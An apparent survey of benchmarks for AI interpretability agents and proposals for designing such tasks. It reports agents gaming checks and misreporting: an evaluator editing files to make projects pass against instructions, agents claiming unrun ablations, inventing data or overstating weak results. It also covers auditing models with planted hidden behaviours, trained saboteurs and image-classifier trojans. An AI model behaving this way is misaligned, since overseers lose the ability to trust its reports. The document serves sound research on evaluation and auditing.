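*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) asked ten agents to find which of the 131,072 features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text or clinical symptoms. It used 20 concepts and autoencoders for two layers of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters. An agent writes test texts, sees which features they activate, and compares candidates on further texts. It can repeat this any number of times before submitting one feature.

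The benchmark compares that feature with a reference feature, which people had selected using Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. The agent sees neither the reference nor the texts used for scoring. There are three scores:

Rank = 100 × 2r_ref / (r + r_ref)

Activation = 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1)

Steering = 100 × (T − T_control) / 4

In the first, r is the submitted feature's average rank when all features are ordered by how strongly they respond to texts about the concept, and r_ref is the reference feature's average rank. If the reference averages 5th and the submission 15th, the score is 50. AUROC is the probability that a text about the concept activates the feature more than an unrelated or misleading text does. For steering, the evaluator adds the feature to Gemma's activations, and another language model rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears in the output. T_control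 is the higher of two ratings, one with the activations unchanged and one with a random change to them. Negative activation and steering scores count as zero.

| Score | Reference features | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 100 | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Activation | 98.9 | 92.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.8 | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |
| Average of the three | 85.6 | 65.8 (Kimi K3) |

The agents usually designed sensible experiments but sometimes misread the results. To find a feature for Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It then submitted a feature that had activated more strongly on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), and that feature scored zero for steering. GLM-5.2's candidate feature for clinical symptoms responded strongly to a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, but the agent dismissed this as negligible.

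Opus 5 did much better with cats. It found a feature that responded to sentences about cats, tried it on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", and rejected it because the feature was detecting the letters "cat" and not the animal. Searching more widely didn't reliably help. Opus 5 tested 80 candidates per concept on average and Kimi K3 only 32, but their overall scores were almost the same.

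Tan and colleagues treat the low steering scores as a gap in the agents' abilities, but the comparison with the reference features isn't quite fair. The agents could measure activations but apparently couldn't steer Gemma before submitting, so they had to choose a feature without testing how well it steered. Some of the reference features, including the one for cats, came from public steering presets, so people had presumably picked them because they steer well.

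The reference feature isn't necessarily the right answer either. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference, 88.8 to 85.0. But its rank score was only 3.97 because its average position was about 49 times further down the list. This lowered its overall score to 64, compared with the reference's 95. Whether it is a worse feature depends on what someone wants to use it for.

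*Automating Interpretability with Agents*, a LessWrong post, raises a similar doubt about scores for feature descriptions. The researchers checked the first 50 features in a Gemma 2 autoencoder and found identifiable faults in 38% of the descriptions from Delphi, an existing automated tool. They then built an agent to fix those faults, but it only matched Delphi's scores. Human experts scored worse than both. The experts may have written worse descriptions, but the score may also reward something other than a good description.

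### Explaining published circuits

One way to test an agent is to see whether it can reproduce a published explanation. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tried this on six circuit analyses in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). The analyses included indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small and entity tracking (remembering which object is in which box) in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

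The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of the components in each circuit and had to work out what each one did. It used attention patterns, activation patching and the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into predictions of the next token. It then grouped components with similar functions. GPT-5 matched the agent's explanations to the published ones.

The agent was competitive with the human analyses but usually didn't match them perfectly. It also did about as well as a much simpler system that received a fixed batch of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one go. Designing its own experiments therefore seems to have added little to the agent's score, even though it averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. The task was also fairly forgiving, because each circuit had only two to seven published descriptions to match, and with two, a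 random choice would be right half the time.

Haklay and colleagues then found mistakes in the answer key. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The judge would mark an agent wrong for noticing this. In the published account of entity tracking, several heads also didn't consistently do what was described. An agent can also disagree with the key without either being wrong, since several explanations can fit one network.

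A more serious problem is that the agent may have known the answers beforehand. When asked about the indirect object identification circuit without access to tools, Claude Opus 4.1 listed individual heads and their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. An agent with this knowledge can score well even if its experiments are useless.

Memorisation was hard to detect from the agent's work. Claude didn't mention that it recognised the task, and it usually avoided the published terminology. Its explanations were also imperfect, so an imperfect score doesn't rule out memorisation. For entity tracking, Claude didn't say it knew the paper but could still guess a similar algorithm. Researchers have published so few detailed circuits that an informed guess will often be close.

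Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on its experiments by mixing the real results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance changed little until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped substantially. The agent therefore wasn't relying on memory alone, but at lower levels of noise it could have used memory to fill in what the shuffling obscured.

### A check without an answer key

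Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't use human explanations. If two attention heads perform the same function, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They separately swap the weights that determine where each head attends and the weights that determine what it copies. They use the average change in predictions as the distance between the heads.

A standard measure called the silhouette score then shows whether heads are closer to others in their own group than to those in the nearest other group. For one head, it is

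s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to its own group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score suggests that the head belongs elsewhere.

Across five tasks, average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.21 for the published groups, from −0.13 to 0.07 for the agent's groups, and from −0.28 to −0.18 for random groups. On four of the five tasks, the agent's better-scoring groupings tended to agree more with the published ones. On the fifth, indirect object identification in Pythia-160M, score and agreement were almost unrelated.

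This check is useful for choosing between several runs of an agent, but it tests only the grouping. An agent that correctly grouped all the name movers but described them as detecting punctuation would get full credit. Haklay and colleagues call the check a proof of concept and don't claim that it solves the other problems.

### Circuits with a built-in mechanism

Another way to avoid a doubtful answer key is to use networks whose mechanisms were chosen in advance. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 such networks from InterpBench, with 163 components in total. It leaves out indirect object identification because agents might have memorised it.

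The HyVE agent receives the circuit and five examples of the task's inputs and outputs. For each component, it makes observations, proposes a function and tests the proposal by intervening on the network. It can try up to three hypotheses. At the end, it assigns each component one of five broad labels and describes what the component does and what task the whole circuit performs.

| Model running HyVE | Correct label | Description score | Correct task | Code that ran without error |
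|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The labels were the easiest part. One label, "mapper", is right for 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always chose it would get 44%. The description score, which runs from 0 to 1, is conservative because Khan and colleagues used the lower of two language models' scores. Even so, the agents were much better at saying what a circuit was for than at explaining how its parts worked.

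People who rated a sample of the work found that the three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on their observations. The models had more trouble testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code, but its tests were weaker.

When agents skipped the causal tests, the share of tasks that Gemini identified correctly fell by 14 percentage points. GPT-5.4's share fell by only 3 points, and its description score hardly changed. Agents can therefore get much of their score without the causal evidence that is supposed to justify an explanation.

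On 31 of the tasks, HyVE and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, were equally good at identifying the task when both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without ever loading the network, much as one person had found Casper's hidden rule without interpreting his network. A known algorithm makes the answer easy to mark, but it can also let an agent find the answer without interpreting the network.

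Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. They used targeted interventions to work out the reference functions of the circuit's ten components themselves. Three people judged the agents' descriptions.

| Model running HyVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Score on the same 0 to 1 scale | Score on the small networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
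| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

Two of the three agents did better on the 8-billion-parameter model than on the tiny networks. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the small networks, did far worse on the large model because it often mistook activity that only correlated with the answer for a cause of it. The large-model test covered one circuit with ten components and used different judges and answer keys, so it can't establish a trend. But the results don't support the idea that agents struggle mainly with large models, or that good scores on small models will carry over to large ones.

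### Do agents report what their experiments found?

An agent may claim more in its written report than its experiments show. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) therefore built another agent that judges interpretability research by running the code. They applied it to 30 projects. Agents had replicated published work in ten of them and investigated open-ended questions in another ten, and people had written the remaining ten.

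One agent replicating the indirect object identification circuit reported that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, even though the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that it slightly favoured the wrong name on average. Another agent claimed to have found the circuit for handling unanswerable questions, although removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. A third tested its acronym circuit on just the first 20 examples without saying so. The result was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full set, so the shortcut didn't inflate it.

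More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence, which includes whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Some failures were coding errors that the agent later fixed, so this doesn't mean that 90% of the projects had wrong conclusions. The projects by people also had problems, including missing experiments and a notebook that wouldn't open.

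The scoring was also strict. Bai and colleagues ran their evaluator three times and counted a check as failed if any run failed it. If each run independently had a 10% chance of wrongly failing a sound check, this rule would wrongly fail that check 27% of the time.

Running the code still made the evaluator much more useful. It agreed with human reviewers more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% when it couldn't run code. It found 67 of the 87 problems people had identified, plus 51 others. The human reviewers were three of the researchers who built the system, and each project had only one reviewer, so this is weaker evidence than an independent comparison would be.

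In early tests, the evaluator sometimes edited the source files so that a project would pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files, monitored changes, and had a separate agent check its replications. In his talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan, one of the researchers, also discussed agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when, according to their code, they had not.

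Goodfire had described the same tendency from its own work in *You and Your Research Agent* (2025). Agents sometimes invented data when they couldn't fix a bug, presented weak results as meaningful, or treated an obvious error as a breakthrough. A human researcher who saw a suspicious 100% accuracy might look for a bug, but an agent would often accept the result. Goodfire partly blames the lack of a test like those in software engineering, where an agent can at least check whether its program works.

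Goodfire had some success with critics, other agents that look for errors during or after an experiment. It also found agents useful for exploration. It gave an agent a sparse autoencoder for Evo 2, a model of DNA, along with the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. The agent found one associated with ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery that makes proteins. Researchers had already reported the same feature, so Goodfire could recognise the success. But this is a selected example, and Goodfire gives no success rate.

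### Finding planted behaviours

Planted answers also let researchers test agents on more open-ended investigations. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes three agents that look for worrying behaviour in language models. One investigates a model using conversations, data analysis and interpretability tools. Another builds tests for a specified behaviour, and a third holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel.

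The third agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, and 88% of the second agent's tests measured what they were meant to. The investigator had the hardest task because it had to find a hidden flaw without knowing what to look for. It succeeded 13% of the time in one version of this exercise, according to an unofficial summary of the project. The difference suggests that agents do much better when told what to measure, although the three agents also had different tools and jobs.

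*AuditBench* (2026) turned this approach into a shared test with 56 models, each containing one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Anthropic released the benchmark partly because nobody knew which tools were worth giving to investigator agents. An agent receives different sets of tools while the target models stay the same. Because the hidden behaviours are also known, researchers can attribute a difference in success to the tools more confidently than they could by comparing separate studies.

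In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic without training them to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and didn't flag either of two harmless models. The test covered only five models, and a saboteur that concealed its behaviour would presumably be harder to catch.

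An auditing agent can discover a planted behaviour, such as flattering users, just by talking to the model, without learning which parts of the network produce it. These results are therefore good evidence that agents can find some hidden behaviours, but weak evidence that they can explain circuits.

### Improving a score and answering an open question

Agents look most capable when they can repeatedly change something and measure whether it has improved. In *Agentic-iModels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to design statistical models that predict well and are easy for another language model to understand. These models work on tables of data, so this kind of interpretability differs from reverse engineering a transformer.

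The interpretability score comes from questions with known answers. For example, a fitted model might print the equation y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. A language model reads only this text and must predict y when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The right answer is 5.97. Other questions ask which input matters most or what change would produce a particular output.

The agents saw 43 such tests while they worked, and Singh and colleagues kept another 157 for the final evaluation. An agent could have made its models print the answers to the first 43. The instructions prohibited this, but the new tests provided a better check. One of the resulting models passed 71% of the new tests, compared with 17% for TabPFN, an existing model that predicted only slightly better. Ordinary linear regression passed 69%, but its predictions were much worse.

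Singh and colleagues have good evidence that agents can improve a given score and that the improvement carries over to new questions. The score measures what one language model can work out from a model's printed description. A higher score doesn't establish that a person would understand that model better, and there is no directly equivalent score for the mechanism of a large language model.

Agents did far worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. One question was about how a language model's personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives inputs unlike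 its training data. Both questions allowed the agents to study a model's internal activity, though neither is a circuit problem.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with a $3,000 budget for model use and a separate budget for computing. The agents searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help on the research itself, but both papers received clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

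The agents began with reasonable ideas, often similar to the original researchers', but rejected them after small, unconvincing tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few internal signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could.

Both agents could also request reviews from other AI systems, which raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, not by changing the experiments. They didn't start again, even though they had useful criticism and more than half of their model budget left.

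Unlike Bai and colleagues, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to disguise bad results. The agents dropped their more impressive claims when the evidence went against them. An agent can therefore report its results honestly and still fail to answer the question.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approaches. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software led to similar problems, so it is less likely that Opus 4.8 or its software was the only cause. Kirgis and colleagues contrast these failures with several projects in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure, including one where the agents used a weaker model to help train a stronger one.

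Agents can clearly improve a measurable result, and they can often recover a known answer. Neither ability shows that they can correctly explain a network when there is no known answer to check against. They may sometimes do so, but without some other strong test, researchers can't easily tell correct explanations from plausible mistakes.

### Do the three properties predict agents' success?

Missing results are easier to interpret in the agent studies than in the 2022 list. Researchers assign the problems, so a missing result usually means that the agent failed, not that nobody tried. But the studies combine ground truth, model size and success criteria in ways that make their effects hard to separate.

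| Task | Known algorithm | Small network | Scoring rule fixed in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterpBench circuits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Description scores of 0.25 to 0.59 |
| Three-number addition in Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | Yes | 1 to 8 of 10 components correct |
| Features in Gemma 2 9B | No | No | Yes | Best average of 65.8, against 85.6 for the reference |
| Two unpublished research questions | No | Varied | No, expert review | Both papers rejected |

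Size looks even less important for agents than it did for people. The InterpBench networks are tiny, but agents still made frequent errors with array shapes and the software for intervening on activations. Finding features in Gemma 2 9B needed much less engineering because the benchmark handled the model and gave the agents a simple interface. An agent may therefore find a large network with good tools easier to study than a small one that it has to take apart on its own.

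A known algorithm helps researchers grade an agent's work, as it helped people check their own. It is less clear that having a known algorithm helps the agent explain the mechanism. The circuits in InterpBench all implement exact, known programs, yet the best description score was only 0.59. On a familiar task, the model may also have already read the explanation or be able to guess it, which was hardly a concern with volunteers working on new problems in 2022.

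A clear success criterion looks like the best-supported of the three predictors, since the agents did worst on the two questions without a fixed score. But those questions were also much longer and more original than the other tasks, and the agents had to choose their own methods. A fixed score might have made the questions easier to answer, or only made it easier to replace them with something measurable. Almost every other study here has a fixed score because its researchers needed one to compare agents, so there are few examples of agents failing without one.

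Few of these studies change one property and keep the others the same. *AuditBench* changes the agent's tools, Khan and colleagues remove parts of the agent's procedure, and Tan and colleagues compare models on identical tasks. These comparisons don't test whether a smaller network, a known algorithm or a clearer criterion would have helped. Comparing the addition circuit in Llama with the InterpBench circuits comes closest to a test of size, but the two also differ in task, number of components and judges.

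Results also depend heavily on the language model, as HyVE's scores on the InterpBench circuits show. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, the agents' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with their models' scores on a general measure of ability. Haklay and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1, while Tan and colleagues could use Claude Opus 5, so even a large difference between the two studies' results might be due more to the models than to the problems.

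## How should an interpretability problem be written as a task for an agent?

Someone who picked a row from the 2022 list could read Nanda's longer post, ask him what he meant, and drop the question if it turned out to be dull. An agent may get only the text of the task. If that text is row 2.36, "What's up with few-shot learning? How does it work?", the agent has to choose the model, the experiments and the standard of proof. Kirgis and colleagues' two agents made such choices badly, but whoever writes the task can make most of them beforehand.

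### What the task should contain

A complete task has seven parts, and each guards against a failure that people or agents have already run into.

| Part | What the task writer supplies | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data | Exact weights and a way to generate inputs | Toy addition networks end up as the answer to a question about larger language models |
| Question | A question about the mechanism whose answer could be wrong | An agent recovers the task's rule without opening the network |
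| Form of the answer | Code or formulas that predict what happens inside the network | A judge has to decide whether a description is close enough |
| Test and threshold | A calculation and a pass mark | An agent presents a weak result as strong support |
| Hidden check | Inputs or answers that the agent can't see | The agent fits its answer to the visible test |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, computing time and guesses | A high score reflects spending or lucky guesses |
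| Null report | The evidence needed to report that no simple mechanism exists | The agent has to invent a mechanism or fail |

The pass mark needs calibrating, which a task writer can do by running the test on a correct explanation, a random one and a plausible wrong one, then choosing a mark that only the correct one reaches. If the correct explanation fails, as the perfect autoencoder sometimes did in Chanin's audit, the test is faulty.

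*AuditBench* handles several of these parts well. Its software keeps prompting the agent until the agent has written 25,000 tokens, so it can't stop early. The agent then submits ten predictions, and a language model checks whether any matches the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each target model and set of tools. They used only 12 of the 56 models while designing the tools.

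Allowing ten predictions is generous, though, because the benchmark has only 14 behaviours and the paper describes all of them. An agent that had read the paper could name ten at random and be right 71% of the time (10/14) without using the model, whereas the best tool in the original experiments reached 58%.

Casper's second challenge shows why a task should accept a report that the expected mechanism isn't there. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that the network hadn't learned Casper's rule. Casper could accept that argument, but an automatic grader with only his rule as its answer key would have marked their answer wrong.

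An agent shouldn't get credit just for giving up. It could report how the accuracy of its best explanation changes as the explanation gets longer. If 50 constants reproduce 20% of a network's answers and 5,000 reproduce only 60%, there is probably no short explanation of the kind the agent tried. The task writer can also include decoys, which are networks that memorised random answers, so the correct report is that no short explanation exists. If 5 of 20 networks are decoys, an agent that always gives up scores 25%, and one that never gives up scores at most 75%. But these decoys are fairly easy to recognise. A network that gives correct answers through a messy patchwork would be harder to recognise, and the task writer may not know that it works that way.

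The next three tasks apply this format to rows from the list. Their pass marks and budgets are proposals, and a trial run might show that some are too strict or too easy.

### Row 3.7: Fibonacci-style sequences

Row 3.7 of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is "Calculating sequences with Fibonnaci-style recurrence (predicting next element from the previous two)". The algorithm is obvious and a small network should be enough, so the problem lacks only a success criterion.

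The row also leaves out a few details that affect the answer. Fibonacci numbers grow without limit, but a network has a fixed set of outputs, so the finished task uses remainders after dividing by 113. With remainders, the ordinary Fibonacci rule is just modular addition of the last two numbers, and a language model's training data may include explanations of how networks do that. A less familiar rule is to multiply the last number by 3, multiply the one before it by 5, and add the results. Starting from 1 and 2, this gives 11, then 43, then 71 (184 minus 113).

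The new rule makes a memorised answer easier to catch. Let a be the last number and b the one before it. In the published account of modular addition, both inputs rotate at the same frequency k. A network that used rotation to calculate 3a + 5b would need to rotate a at frequency 3k and b at 5k, or 42 and 70 for k = 14. An agent that repeated the published account would predict the same frequency for both.

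There is a second ambiguity, because the network could ignore the last number altogether. If c is the number before b, then a = 3b + 5c, so

3a + 5b = 3(3b + 5c) + 5b = 14b + 15c

For the sequence 1, 2, 11, 43, both formulas predict 71. Changing the 2 to a 3 leaves the first formula's prediction at 71 but raises the second's to 86. The two formulas give the same prediction for every ordinary sequence, so the hidden check uses altered ones.

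| Part | Finished task for row 3.7 |
|---|---|
| Model and data | A two-layer transformer with fixed weights, and all 12,769 eight-number sequences that follow the rule |
| Question | Which earlier numbers does the network use, and how does it combine them? |
| Form of the answer | Formulas that predict each last-layer neuron's activation, with at most ten fitted constants per neuron |
| Test and threshold | With the predicted activations in place of the real ones, at least 95% of the network's answers stay the same |
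| Hidden check | The same test on sequences with one altered number |
| Budget | 200,000 tokens, two hours on one graphics processor, one submission |
| Null report | Accuracy of the best formulas with 10, 100 and 1,000 constants per neuron |

The limit on constants stops an agent from submitting a table of each neuron's 12,769 activations. The task writer also has to confirm that replacing the activations with their averages ruins the network's answers. Otherwise the last layer may hardly matter, and almost any formulas would pass.

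This version keeps nearly all of the original question. It mainly loses the beginner's freedom to try different recurrences and see which ones are hard for a network. It also requires far more work from the task writer than Nanda's one-line question did.

### Row 4.29: a neuron with several meanings

In row 4.29, a neuron in a one-layer language model responds to several unrelated things. The row includes the question "Can you figure out how the model disambiguates what feature it is?" The model is small, but nobody has a list of what the neuron responds to or a way to check the answer.

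*200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition* gives the useful hint that a neuron in a one-layer model can affect only the output scores. Suppose a neuron responds to both Python code and French text, and always adds 2 to the scores of "numpy" (a Python library) and "le". The neuron can't favour the right word on its own because it raises both scores equally. In Python text, other parts of the model might add 1 to "numpy" and subtract 3 from "le", which leaves scores of 3 and −1. In French text, they would do the opposite. The question is then which other parts do this.

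A program can recognise Python and French fairly reliably, so a neuron with two such meanings provides a partial substitute for a known algorithm. The success criterion can come from activation patching. Let d be the score for "numpy" minus the score for "le". In the example, d is 4 in Python text and −4 in French text. The agent names a small set of parts, and the test copies their activations from Python text into French text:

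share recovered = (d after copying − d in French) / (d in Python − d in French)

If copying moves d from −4 to 2.4, the set recovers 6.4/8, or 80%. In the full task, d would be an average over many suitable words.

| Part | Finished task for row 4.29 |
|---|---|
| Model and data | One of Nanda's one-layer models, a chosen neuron, and labelled Python and French texts |
| Question | Which other parts tell the model which meaning applies, and what do they respond to? |
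| Form of the answer | At most 20 neurons or attention heads, with code that predicts when each is active |
| Test and threshold | Copying the named parts recovers at least 80% of the difference, and the code explains at least 70% of the variation in each part's activity |
| Hidden check | New texts, including Python programs with French comments |
| Budget | 300,000 tokens, four hours on one graphics processor, one submission |
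| Null report | The smallest set that recovers 80%, if it has more than 20 parts |

The mixed texts matter because an ordinary sample would contain very few of them. Nanda distinguished between a neuron's meanings appearing separately and appearing together. If a neuron has two meanings and each occurs independently in 1% of texts, about 2% of texts contain exactly one of them and only 0.01% contain both. An explanation could therefore fail on every text that contains both and still look almost perfect on an ordinary sample.

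The agent also needs to be free to reject the usual explanation for a neuron that responds to unrelated things, which is that the network has too few neurons for its features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other explanations. In one, the network has enough neurons, but its features don't line up with single neurons. For example, Python might raise neurons 1 and 2 together, while French raises neuron 1 and lowers neuron 2. Neuron 1 then responds to both Python and French, but the model can tell them apart by using both neurons.

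Training a sparse autoencoder to find the neuron's separate features would be an easier task for the agent, but it would not answer the actual question. *What are polysemantic neurons?* points out that splitting such neurons into features does not explain how the network uses them.

The patching task also captures only part of the original problem. It uses meanings that a program can recognise, which may be the least confusing ones. The parts that separate Python from French might do so for many other reasons, so the test can't show that they developed to compensate for this neuron.

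### Row 2.36: few-shot learning

Few-shot learning has none of the three properties. The *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* lists no completed work on it (row 2.36). *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence* calls it an open research question why large language models learn so effectively from their prompts.

Nanda suggested starting with one concrete few-shot problem. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* did roughly this with Boolean expressions, such as "True and not False", in Code Llama-13B. Its method found a circuit with 0.04% of the model's connections that matched the full model's performance when the prompt contained examples. It found another equally small circuit for prompts that contained instructions.

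Each circuit also worked well with the other kind of prompt. This suggests that much of the few-shot circuit evaluates Boolean expressions, regardless of how the model learns what the task is. A circuit can therefore match the model's performance on a few-shot task without explaining much about how the model learns from examples.

A better test would keep the words the same and change only the rule. One prompt could label fruits "red" and animals "blue", and another could reverse the labels. The correct answer for "horse" would be "blue" in the first prompt and "red" in the second. In both, the model has to classify a horse as an animal and get the label for animals from the examples. To test an agent's claim about where the model stores the rule, the evaluator can copy the activation at that location from the second prompt into the first. If the claim is right, the answer should change from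 "blue" to "red".

| Part | Finished task for row 2.36 |
|---|---|
| Model and data | GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and prompts for ten pairs of opposite labelling rules |
| Question | Does the model store the rule in the same place for different tasks? |
| Form of the answer | One layer, one position in the prompt, and a set of directions in the activations |
| Test and threshold | Copying those directions changes the answer to the one expected on at least 80% of new prompts |
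| Hidden check | Ten more pairs of rules, which sort words by other properties |
| Budget | 500,000 tokens, 12 hours on one graphics processor, one submission |
| Null report | The best location for each pair separately, with evidence that none works for all ten |

The labelling rules provide ground truth for the task, and the copying test provides a success criterion. GPT-J is still large, so the task writer should also supply working code for reading and changing its activations.

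The finished task covers only a fraction of the original question. An agent could pass without explaining how the model works out the rule from the examples, or why training produces this ability. The task also leaves out skills that nobody can reduce to a labelling rule, such as continuing a story in the style of two sample paragraphs. Even a complete answer for GPT-J might not apply to the same model earlier in training. In Minegishi's experiments, networks that learned to infer a task from examples went through several phases, each with its own circuit.

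### Planted answers in larger networks

Planting an answer in a large network can provide ground truth, so the task doesn't need a tiny model. Whoever made the change knows one fact about the network for certain, even if they understand nothing else about it.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in ResNet50, a standard image classifier with 1,000 categories. For one trojan, they changed the labels of some training images that contained forks to "cicada". They altered about 1 in 1,500 images for each trojan of this type, then trained the network on the whole collection twice more. The fork trojan worked on 30.8% of test images. Trojans triggered by an inserted patch, such as a smiley, or by a change to the style of the whole picture worked 82% to 100% of the time. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell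 by only 2.9 percentage points.

Researchers have ground truth about the behaviour, so they can mark "forks make ResNet50 answer cicada" as correct without understanding the rest of the network. But they have no ground truth about the mechanism, because training determined which neurons connect forks with cicadas and the researchers don't know which ones those are.

The competition Casper had planned after his first challenges used this network. It ran from September 2023 to March 2024, with a $4,000 prize for beating the 49% record. Entrants submitted ten pictures or captions for each trojan, and 100 people used these to answer the multiple-choice questions. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a method from Yun's team set a new record. Patches and natural objects were discoverable, but style triggers remained difficult.

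A second contest was closer to a real investigation. Casper had planted four more trojans and kept their triggers secret, and entrants could make one guess for each. They had no list of options, so lucky guesses were much less likely than in the main contest. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists five successful entries: two found all four triggers, two found three and one found one.

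Anthropic has also used planted answers to test people. In a 2025 auditing game, human teams investigated a language model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. *AuditBench* reuses several ideas from that project, including training a model on invented documents that describe its own behaviour. It also gives agents a technique from the project in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal information it was trained to conceal as an assistant.

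### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that develops naturally. Casper and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, and in 2024 that real bugs may not resemble trojans. In the competition, both of the methods that found all four secret triggers compared the altered network with an unaltered one, but someone looking for a natural flaw may have no unaltered copy.

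*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this objection with 33 language models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, each given extra training on a narrow subject. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the new model's and found clear signs of the subject, even when both models were reading unrelated text. An agent that used these differences identified the purpose of the training much better than agents without access to activations. The researchers concluded that the signs were stronger than those from realistic training, and recommended mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training data.

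The developers of a new model usually have earlier versions of it, so a task that lets the agent compare versions can be realistic. A task writer should provide the original model only if a real investigator would have it.

How much a tool helps also depends on how the behaviour was planted. *AuditBench* trained half of its models on invented documents and the other half on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method. The best tool found 87% of the behaviours in models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing. It helped much less on models trained on conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared when these also had the stronger training. A single average over all 56 models would hide this difference, so a set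 of planted tasks should use several methods and report the results for each separately.

Even when a planted flaw is realistic, an agent might find a genuine flaw that nobody planted, and a grader using the planted flaw as the answer key would give the agent no credit. People should therefore read a sample of the answers that the grader marked wrong.

### Existing puzzles and published solutions

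Task writers can use the many small networks in InterpBench and ARC's AlgZoo, or the puzzles that several groups publish. *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (McDougall, 2023) collected challenges to accompany ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers. Its networks found the first unique character in a sequence, added numbers or sorted lists.

These inspired *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a series in which Bau Lab, a university research group, released a trained network each month and invited people to work out its algorithm. The April puzzle, *Max of List* (2026), had two networks that find the largest number in a list. The easier one handles numbers from 0 to 9, each a single token. The harder one handles numbers up to 99 and has to combine separate tokens for the tens and the units. The May puzzle was a network that counts the different symbols in a sequence of ten. Bau Lab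 then took a summer break and planned to return in September.

These puzzles supply the model, the data and the question, but the April puzzle calls for a clear notebook with labelled plots and has no numerical pass mark. Anyone adapting it for agents would have to add a pass mark, a hidden check and a null report.

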